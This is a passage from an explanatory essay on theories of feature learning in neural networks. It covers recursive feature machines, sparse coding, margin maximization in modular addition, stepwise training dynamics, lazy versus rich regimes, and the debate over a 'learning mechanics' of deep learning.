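Much of this mathematics is older than the current interest in neural networks; statisticians worked with average gradients in the 1980s. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that with a linear model, the recursive feature machine becomes a general form of iteratively reweighted least squares, a well-studied method for finding solutions that use few inputs. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) examines this linear case further, with noisy data. In the general case, people can still follow each step, but researchers had to discover the striped matrices and the failures on symmetric data.

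Researchers have since extended the method. A single AGOP averages over all the data, which is a drawback if different inputs matter in different cases, as when weekends raised the bicycle shop's hires on dry days and lowered them on rainy ones. *xRFM* therefore adds a tree that divides the data, so that each part can have its own features. The original machine also learns only features of the raw input, like the first layer of a network. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a version with many layers, each of which transforms the data with the learned matrix and then applies random weights and a fixed function. The machine can also do worse than neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies it to close this gap.

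The method can also find directions inside a language model. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits recursive feature machines to a model's activations and uses the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as "concept vectors". These vectors can be used to detect a concept or change how strongly the model expresses it. Unlike a linear probe, the machine can find a concept that depends on several directions. But as with a probe, the name of the concept comes from the examples people chose for training.

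UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* (2024) compared the original research to an X-ray of neural networks. The picture from the lipstick network revealed something unexpected, but people could interpret it only because its entries were pixels and they recognised the eyes. In a later layer, the same formula gives weights on hidden units, and someone still has to find out what those units respond to.

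Even with named inputs, the matrix leaves out much of what a model computes. The function x₁x₂ gave a diagonal of 1, 1 and 0. The function (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has the gradient (x₁, x₂, 0) and gives exactly the same matrix, though it combines the two inputs quite differently. Because the first two diagonal entries are equal, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ also score as highly as x₁ and x₂. To learn which pair the model uses, a person has to look at how it computes its answer.

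## Why gradient descent learns the features it does

Someone can know what a feature stands for, as Olah's team did with the curve detectors, without knowing why training produced it. A full explanation would let people predict the features before they look inside the trained network. The Features at Convergence Theorem alone can't do this. People would have to make the prediction from the data, the architecture (the number and arrangement of the units) and the training rule, including the size of the random starting weights. Researchers can see all of these ingredients. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can also record every weight and activation throughout training, but think prediction is difficult because the ingredients interact in complicated ways. So far, people can make such predictions mainly for simple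 features and small networks.

### Edges in photographs

K-means learned edge detectors from patches of photographs, the first layers of image networks contain them, and some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to derive edge detectors from a simple principle. They supposed that the brain describes what it sees with only a few active cells at a time, and used a computer to find a good way to describe patches of natural photographs under that constraint.

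Their method, *sparse coding*, learns a dictionary for the patches with nearly the same loss as a sparse autoencoder, including the penalty on the weights. Sparse coding searches for the best weights for each patch, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step. The learned dictionary items were short edges, each at a certain position and angle, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

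For example, suppose a strip of eight pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 9. A dictionary with one item per pixel needs all eight items to reproduce the strip. Two items are enough if one is 1 everywhere and the other is −1 on the left half and 1 on the right half. The strip is then 5.5 times the first plus 3.5 times the second. Photographs are full of fairly even surfaces that end abruptly, so items shaped like edges can reproduce them with much less total weight. Random static has no such surfaces, so sparse coding would not find edges in it.

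Olshausen and Field used only photographs and a preference for few active items, so this is a real prediction from the data. It doesn't fully cover image classifiers, though, because their usual loss doesn't penalize active units. The common cause may be the photographs themselves. Simon and colleagues point out that images and sounds share properties such as sparsity, and that this shared structure may lead different networks to learn similar features. The k-means experiments fit this view, since the edges depended more on how the researchers prepared the photographs than on the algorithm.

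Symmetry can also lead to features of this kind. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) connects it to waves like those in the modular addition networks. Suppose a network has to recognise a pattern on a ring of pixels at any rotation. Rotating a wave gives another wave of the same frequency, which is always a mixture of the sine and the cosine at that frequency. One unit with sine weights and one with cosine weights can therefore together handle every rotation, and the sum of their squared outputs stays the same as the pattern rotates.

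Photographs have a rough version of this symmetry, because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. An edge filter looks like a short piece of a wave. Symmetry alone would favour waves that cover the whole image, so something else, such as sparsity or the small size of the filters, has to explain why edge detectors are short.

### Modular addition and the largest margin

A network could solve modular addition in many ways, including by storing the whole table of answers. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why training leads to sines and cosines instead.

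The *margin* on one input is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these over the whole dataset. Scaling up all the weights enlarges the margin, so a fair comparison needs networks whose weights have the same total size. Wei and colleagues had already proved that if weight decay is very weak, the network with the lowest loss has almost the largest margin possible for weights of that total size. One can therefore predict the features without training by finding the network with the largest margin.

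Morwani and colleagues answered this for networks with a single hidden layer. Each unit looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them, squares the total, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) units, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each unit uses a single frequency.
- Every frequency occurs in at least one unit.

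The case p = 7, which has only three different frequencies, shows why a network would use all of them. Suppose the network can divide a total strength of 1 among the frequencies. If it puts everything on frequency 1, the margin is 0.38, as in the earlier example. If it divides the strength equally between frequencies 1 and 2, the best wrong answer scores 0.20 and the margin rises to 0.80. With a third on each frequency, every wrong answer scores −0.17 and the margin is 1.17. (Strength can be divided in this way only under the measure of weight size that Morwani and colleagues chose. Under some other measures, spreading it over more units has a cost.)

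The researchers also constructed a network that has no simple wave structure but still fits every entry of the table. Its margin is smaller. When they trained networks on addition modulo 71, the margin approached the predicted maximum and the weights matched the theory. A network with the usual hinge units and ordinary weight decay also learned waves. For permutations, the same method gives the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues reported.

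The argument covers only the end of training. It assumes that the network sees the whole table and reaches the best possible solution, and it doesn't explain the order in which the features form. It also fits some real networks only in part. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 hidden units, more than the 448 that the theorem requires for p = 113. It learned waves, as the theorem would suggest, but relied on only five of the 56 frequencies, fewer than the theorem would suggest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the transformer had a different architecture and saw only part of the table.

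### One feature at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the course of training as well as its result. The theory covers two-layer networks (one hidden layer and an output layer) whose weights all start very close to zero.

A hidden unit with tiny weights hardly affects the output, so Kunin and colleagues call it *dormant*. Training then alternates between two stages:

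1. The dormant units develop separately. Each one turns towards the direction that would best reduce the network's remaining errors, and grows at a rate that depends on how well its output matches those errors. The total error hardly changes, because all these units are still tiny.
2. One unit becomes large enough to matter, and the error drops. The active units now adjust together until they can't reduce the error any further. This leaves a new set of errors, and the remaining dormant units start to respond to those.

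A unit's *utility* measures how well its output matches the current errors. It is the average over the data of the unit's output times the error (the target minus the current prediction). While the weights are tiny, a unit's direction changes much faster than its size, so the unit has usually settled on a feature long before it has any visible effect.

Suppose the target is y = 4x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The network has one unit per input and no fixed functions, so it computes

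f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

where u is a unit's input weight and v its output weight. The rate at which u₁ changes is v₁(4 − u₁v₁), and the rate at which v₁ changes is u₁(4 − u₁v₁). Near zero, each weight grows in proportion to the other, like compound interest at a rate of 4. For the second unit the rate is only 1. If both units start at a size of 0.001, with equal input and output weights, the first reaches a size of 1 after about ln(1000)/4 = 1.7 units of time and the second after about ln(1000) = 6.9.

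| Time | Active units | Prediction | Error (half the mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 1.7 | none | 0 | 8.5 |
| about 1.7 to 6.9 | first | 4x₁ | 0.5 |
| after about 6.9 | both | 4x₁ + x₂ | 0 |

The error therefore falls in two steps with a long flat stretch between them, although gradient descent follows the same rule throughout. Kunin and colleagues proved that, for networks of this form, their predicted steps become exact as the starting weights shrink to zero.

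In a fully connected linear network, training also has to find the directions. The network first learns the combination of inputs most strongly associated with the outputs, then the next strongest, and so on. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed this in 2013 for carefully chosen starting weights. For tiny random starting weights, Kunin and colleagues conjecture a formula for the error and timing of each step, and it matched their experiments well. They also applied their theory to a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. The transformer learns one direction at a time, starting with the one in which the data vary most.

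In an experiment on addition modulo 20, each number was represented by a pattern of 20 values, and rotating the pattern by one place gave the next number. The pattern was a sum of waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The theory predicts that the network learns the strongest wave first. The predicted error starts at 6.56, drops to 1.56 when the network learns the first wave, then to 0.31, and then to zero. The growth that drives each step depends on the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes this growth eight times slower. The trained network followed the predicted sequence closely, and its 18 hidden units ended up in groups, each with its own frequency.

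Most modular addition experiments use a simpler pattern, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. That pattern contains every frequency equally, so the data doesn't favour any of them. The random starting weights presumably determine which frequencies the network learns. This would explain why Chughtai and colleagues found different features in networks trained on the same permutation task. It would also mean nobody could have predicted the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer without knowing its starting weights.

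Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two-layer networks and that in practice the error often falls smoothly instead of in visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, which is possible but hard to check in a large network.

### Wide networks that learn no features

The size of the starting weights matters because a network can also fit its data without learning any features. This happens in very wide networks with the usual scaling of the weights.

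Suppose a network's output is the sum of the contributions of n hidden units, divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, each contribution only needs to change by 1/√n, as long as they all change in the right direction. With a million units, that is a change of 0.001 each. As the width grows towards infinity, the change in each unit shrinks to zero, but the changes still add up to the required change in output. Every hidden unit therefore still computes almost the same random function as at the start.

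When the weights barely move, the output changes in proportion to their movement, and the network becomes a kernel machine. Its similarity formula is the *neural tangent kernel*. To compare two inputs, the formula lists, for each one, the slopes of the output with respect to every weight at the start of training, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training never changes this formula, so an infinitely wide network of this sort cannot learn to ignore an irrelevant input, just as the bicycle shop's first kernel machine could not learn to ignore the price of tea.

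Chizat and colleagues named this regime "lazy" in 2019. In the "rich" regime, the hidden units do change. Width alone doesn't make a network lazy. If we divide the sum by n instead of √n, each contribution has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however many units there are. Even an infinitely wide network therefore learns features under this scaling.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating an experiment from the 2019 work. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they scaled its output down, the units' weights grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they scaled the output up, the error also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

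Theorists like lazy networks because they can calculate nearly everything about them, including how well the networks will do on new data. These calculations often make deep learning look worse than it is, since networks that learn features can need far fewer examples. Lazy networks are still a useful baseline, because any advantage a real network has over them may come from the features it learned.

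### How much data a feature needs

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples a network needs before it learns a feature. One of its tasks is sparse parity, in which each input is 1 or −1 and the target is the product of a few of them. The network has to find out which ones.

They trained two-layer networks by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. Every unit affects the errors that all the others respond to, so an exact calculation is infeasible. A *mean-field* theory, a standard tool in physics, replaces these separate influences with one average influence. The researchers guess the average, calculate how a typical unit would behave under it, and repeat until the units produce the same average they started with.

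The theory predicts that the network abruptly begins to learn the feature once the number of training examples passes a critical point. Below that point, weight decay and noise keep the units pointing in random directions. Above it, any slight agreement with the target strengthens itself. The real networks changed at roughly the predicted point, but their error on new data then fell much faster than the theory predicted.

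Göring and colleagues traced the difference to the use of an average unit. Real units start with slightly different weights. One that happens to agree better with the target receives larger updates, so it improves faster. This reduces the errors that drive updates to the other units, and weight decay keeps their weights small. With 1,000 examples, a few units in their network had become strongly specialised, while most had hardly changed.

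The researchers then gave each input in the theory its own adjustable scale, which lets relevant inputs grow in importance. The recursive feature machine similarly learns how much each input should count. The revised theory matched the networks' error across different amounts of data and noise. This match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the researchers added the scales after seeing what was missing. But the change is small and has a clear meaning, and it alone accounted for the entire learning curve.

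Exact theories depend on so many details of the architecture and data that people can rarely solve them for realistic cases. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) therefore aim for rougher predictions that cover more kinds of network. They predict only how the number of examples needed grows with quantities such as the number of inputs or the width of a layer.

A network with random weights will occasionally compute something close to the target by luck. A hard target is one for which this almost never happens. If the chance is e^(−E), the number of training examples needed is at least roughly proportional to E. For instance, lowering the chance from e^(−100) to e^(−200) makes such networks e^100 times rarer but only doubles this estimate.

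To estimate E, they compare three ways in which the units of a layer could produce the target:

- The units stay random and pass on what they receive.
- All the units shift slightly towards a useful feature.
- A few units devote themselves entirely to the feature.

The combination with the smallest E is the predicted form of feature learning. Rubin and colleagues report that this method reproduces the growth rates from several exact theories, and that its predictions held in tests on two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks and attention heads. The calculation can be done on paper, but people have to propose the candidate features and the ways of learning them, so it can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought of.

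### Building features on other features

Most of these theories deal mainly with shallow networks, but the features people find most interesting are several layers deep. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for which features each layer learns, given the layer before it.

Let z be the list of activations from the previous layer and y the target, shifted so that its average is 0. The rule forms the table

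C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ

which averages, over the training examples, the target times each product of two activations. It keeps the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, positive or negative. These are the directions whose squares are most strongly associated with the target. The next layer applies random weights and a fixed function to the chosen directions, and the rule starts again with the new activations. (It also keeps the direction most directly correlated with y.)

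If y = x₁x₂ and there are three independent inputs, each 1 or −1, the table is

```
0   1   0
1   0   0
0   0   0
```

The eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues lie along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so neither involves the third input. These two directions are enough to compute the target, because x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4.

This rule lets us predict when depth helps. If the target is y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, the average of y times any product of two inputs is zero, so the first layer learns nothing the second can use. If the target is instead y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first layer can learn the two pairs, and its squared features provide x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as inputs to the second layer. The last term is the product of these two inputs, so the second layer can learn it too. Deep networks should therefore learn complicated features efficiently when simpler parts of those features already help predict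 the target.

The amount of data also affects which features the rule finds. With few examples, the entries of C contain random errors, and the rule finds a feature only if its association with the target stands out from them. Finding a feature takes more examples when that association is weaker or when the layer's activations vary in many independent ways.

Dandi and colleagues derived their rule from gradient descent in an idealised setting. They assumed that training goes layer by layer and that weights start extremely small, and smaller still in later layers. Early in training, the change in a unit's weights w is approximately a fixed direction plus a multiple of Cw, so w grows fastest along the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues.

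They tested the rule on the task of separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. With little data and few training steps, the rule did better than gradient descent applied one layer at a time. Its features also resembled those that gradient descent found early in training, and some were recognisable filters. This is encouraging because the rule never trains the network by gradient descent. However, the evidence is strongest for the start of training and for a task with only two classes. Most of the circuits that Olah's team described come from a fully trained network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object.

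### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginnings of a single science, which they call *learning mechanics*. Like mechanics in physics, it would start from equations of motion, in this case the update rule of gradient descent. It would predict overall quantities rather than the value of every weight, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule.

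Besides solvable models and infinitely wide networks, researchers also study simple laws that hold across many real networks. One concerns the *edge of stability*. If the error is ½sw², where w is a parameter and s measures how sharply the error curves, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. When s is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w jumps back and forth in ever larger steps. In real networks that use all their training data at each step, the sharpest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. With a learning rate of 0.1, it settles near 20. Researchers partly understand why this happens, but not how it affects which features a network learns.

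Further evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Two kinds of image generator can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although the size of this effect depends on the similarity measure. If the architecture makes so little difference, a theory might not need to cover every detail of it.

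Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers describe a network's features and circuits, and according to Imbue's summary *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the job of learning mechanics is to explain why training produces them. Theorists have already taken up one interpretability result by setting out to derive the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a trained network.

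Researchers could also use the theory to test assumptions that interpretability work relies on. Those who use sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that features correspond to directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. Learning mechanics might show when gradient descent produces such features.

Critics of the paper think some theory will probably emerge but doubt it will be broad or useful. They argue that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew from experiments. The best counterexample comes from the theory of wide networks, which shows how to scale the weights and learning rate so that features keep developing at any width. This lets engineers tune a small model and reuse the settings in a large one. According to the critics, people could also find these rules by experiment or with very simple models, and engineers say the academic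 theories haven't helped them with large language models. Imbue, an AI company where Simon works, reports that developers do use this scaling method to train large language models. Both sides may be right about different companies, but neither gives figures.

The critics also object that the theory isn't meant to find the algorithm inside any particular network. Simple models of superposition use much less mathematics, yet they led to sparse autoencoders, which have arguably been more useful than the theory for studying features.

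Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this. They agree that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but answer that partial theories are already useful, for example in designing training algorithms and tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Some people would rather have a theory of data than a theory of learning, and Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary. That seems right, because the data alone don't determine which features a network learns. A lazy network and a rich one can train on the same examples, and only the rich one learns features.

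Practical usefulness may be the wrong test for a theory that explains features. Rules for setting learning rates can be useful without explaining why a network has curve detectors. The theory of Fourier features in modular addition explains a real phenomenon, even though no engineer needs it.

### Features that no theory predicts yet

None of these theories predicts the features that researchers have found in large models. Nobody predicted that Claude 3.5 Haiku would add numbers along parallel paths, and the theories don't explain why Llama-3.1-8B counts months with base-ten arithmetic. Even for image networks, the predictions become vague once features get more complex than edges. For example, researchers explained high-low frequency detectors only after finding them in a network.

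One obstacle is that we have no mathematical description of natural data, such as photographs of dogs or everything people write. For modular addition, the whole dataset is a table with a known symmetry, and every prediction above starts from that. Simon and colleagues list describing natural data as an open problem, along with defining a feature exactly. Without a definition, it isn't clear what a theory should predict about the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because that neuron could count as one feature or several.

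Some researchers have started with single parts of transformers. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a theory of how attention heads learn to copy information. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments with small transformers on two artificial tasks that require the network to learn which earlier positions to look at. Adding attention heads consistently lowered the final error, whether the heads were small or large. The proposed explanation is that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so with more heads, one is more likely to find it.

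This resembles the race between dormant units in Alternating Gradient Flows. If the explanation also holds for large models, a theory might one day predict how likely training is to produce a given feature. Whether the feature appears in a particular model would still depend partly on the random starting weights.
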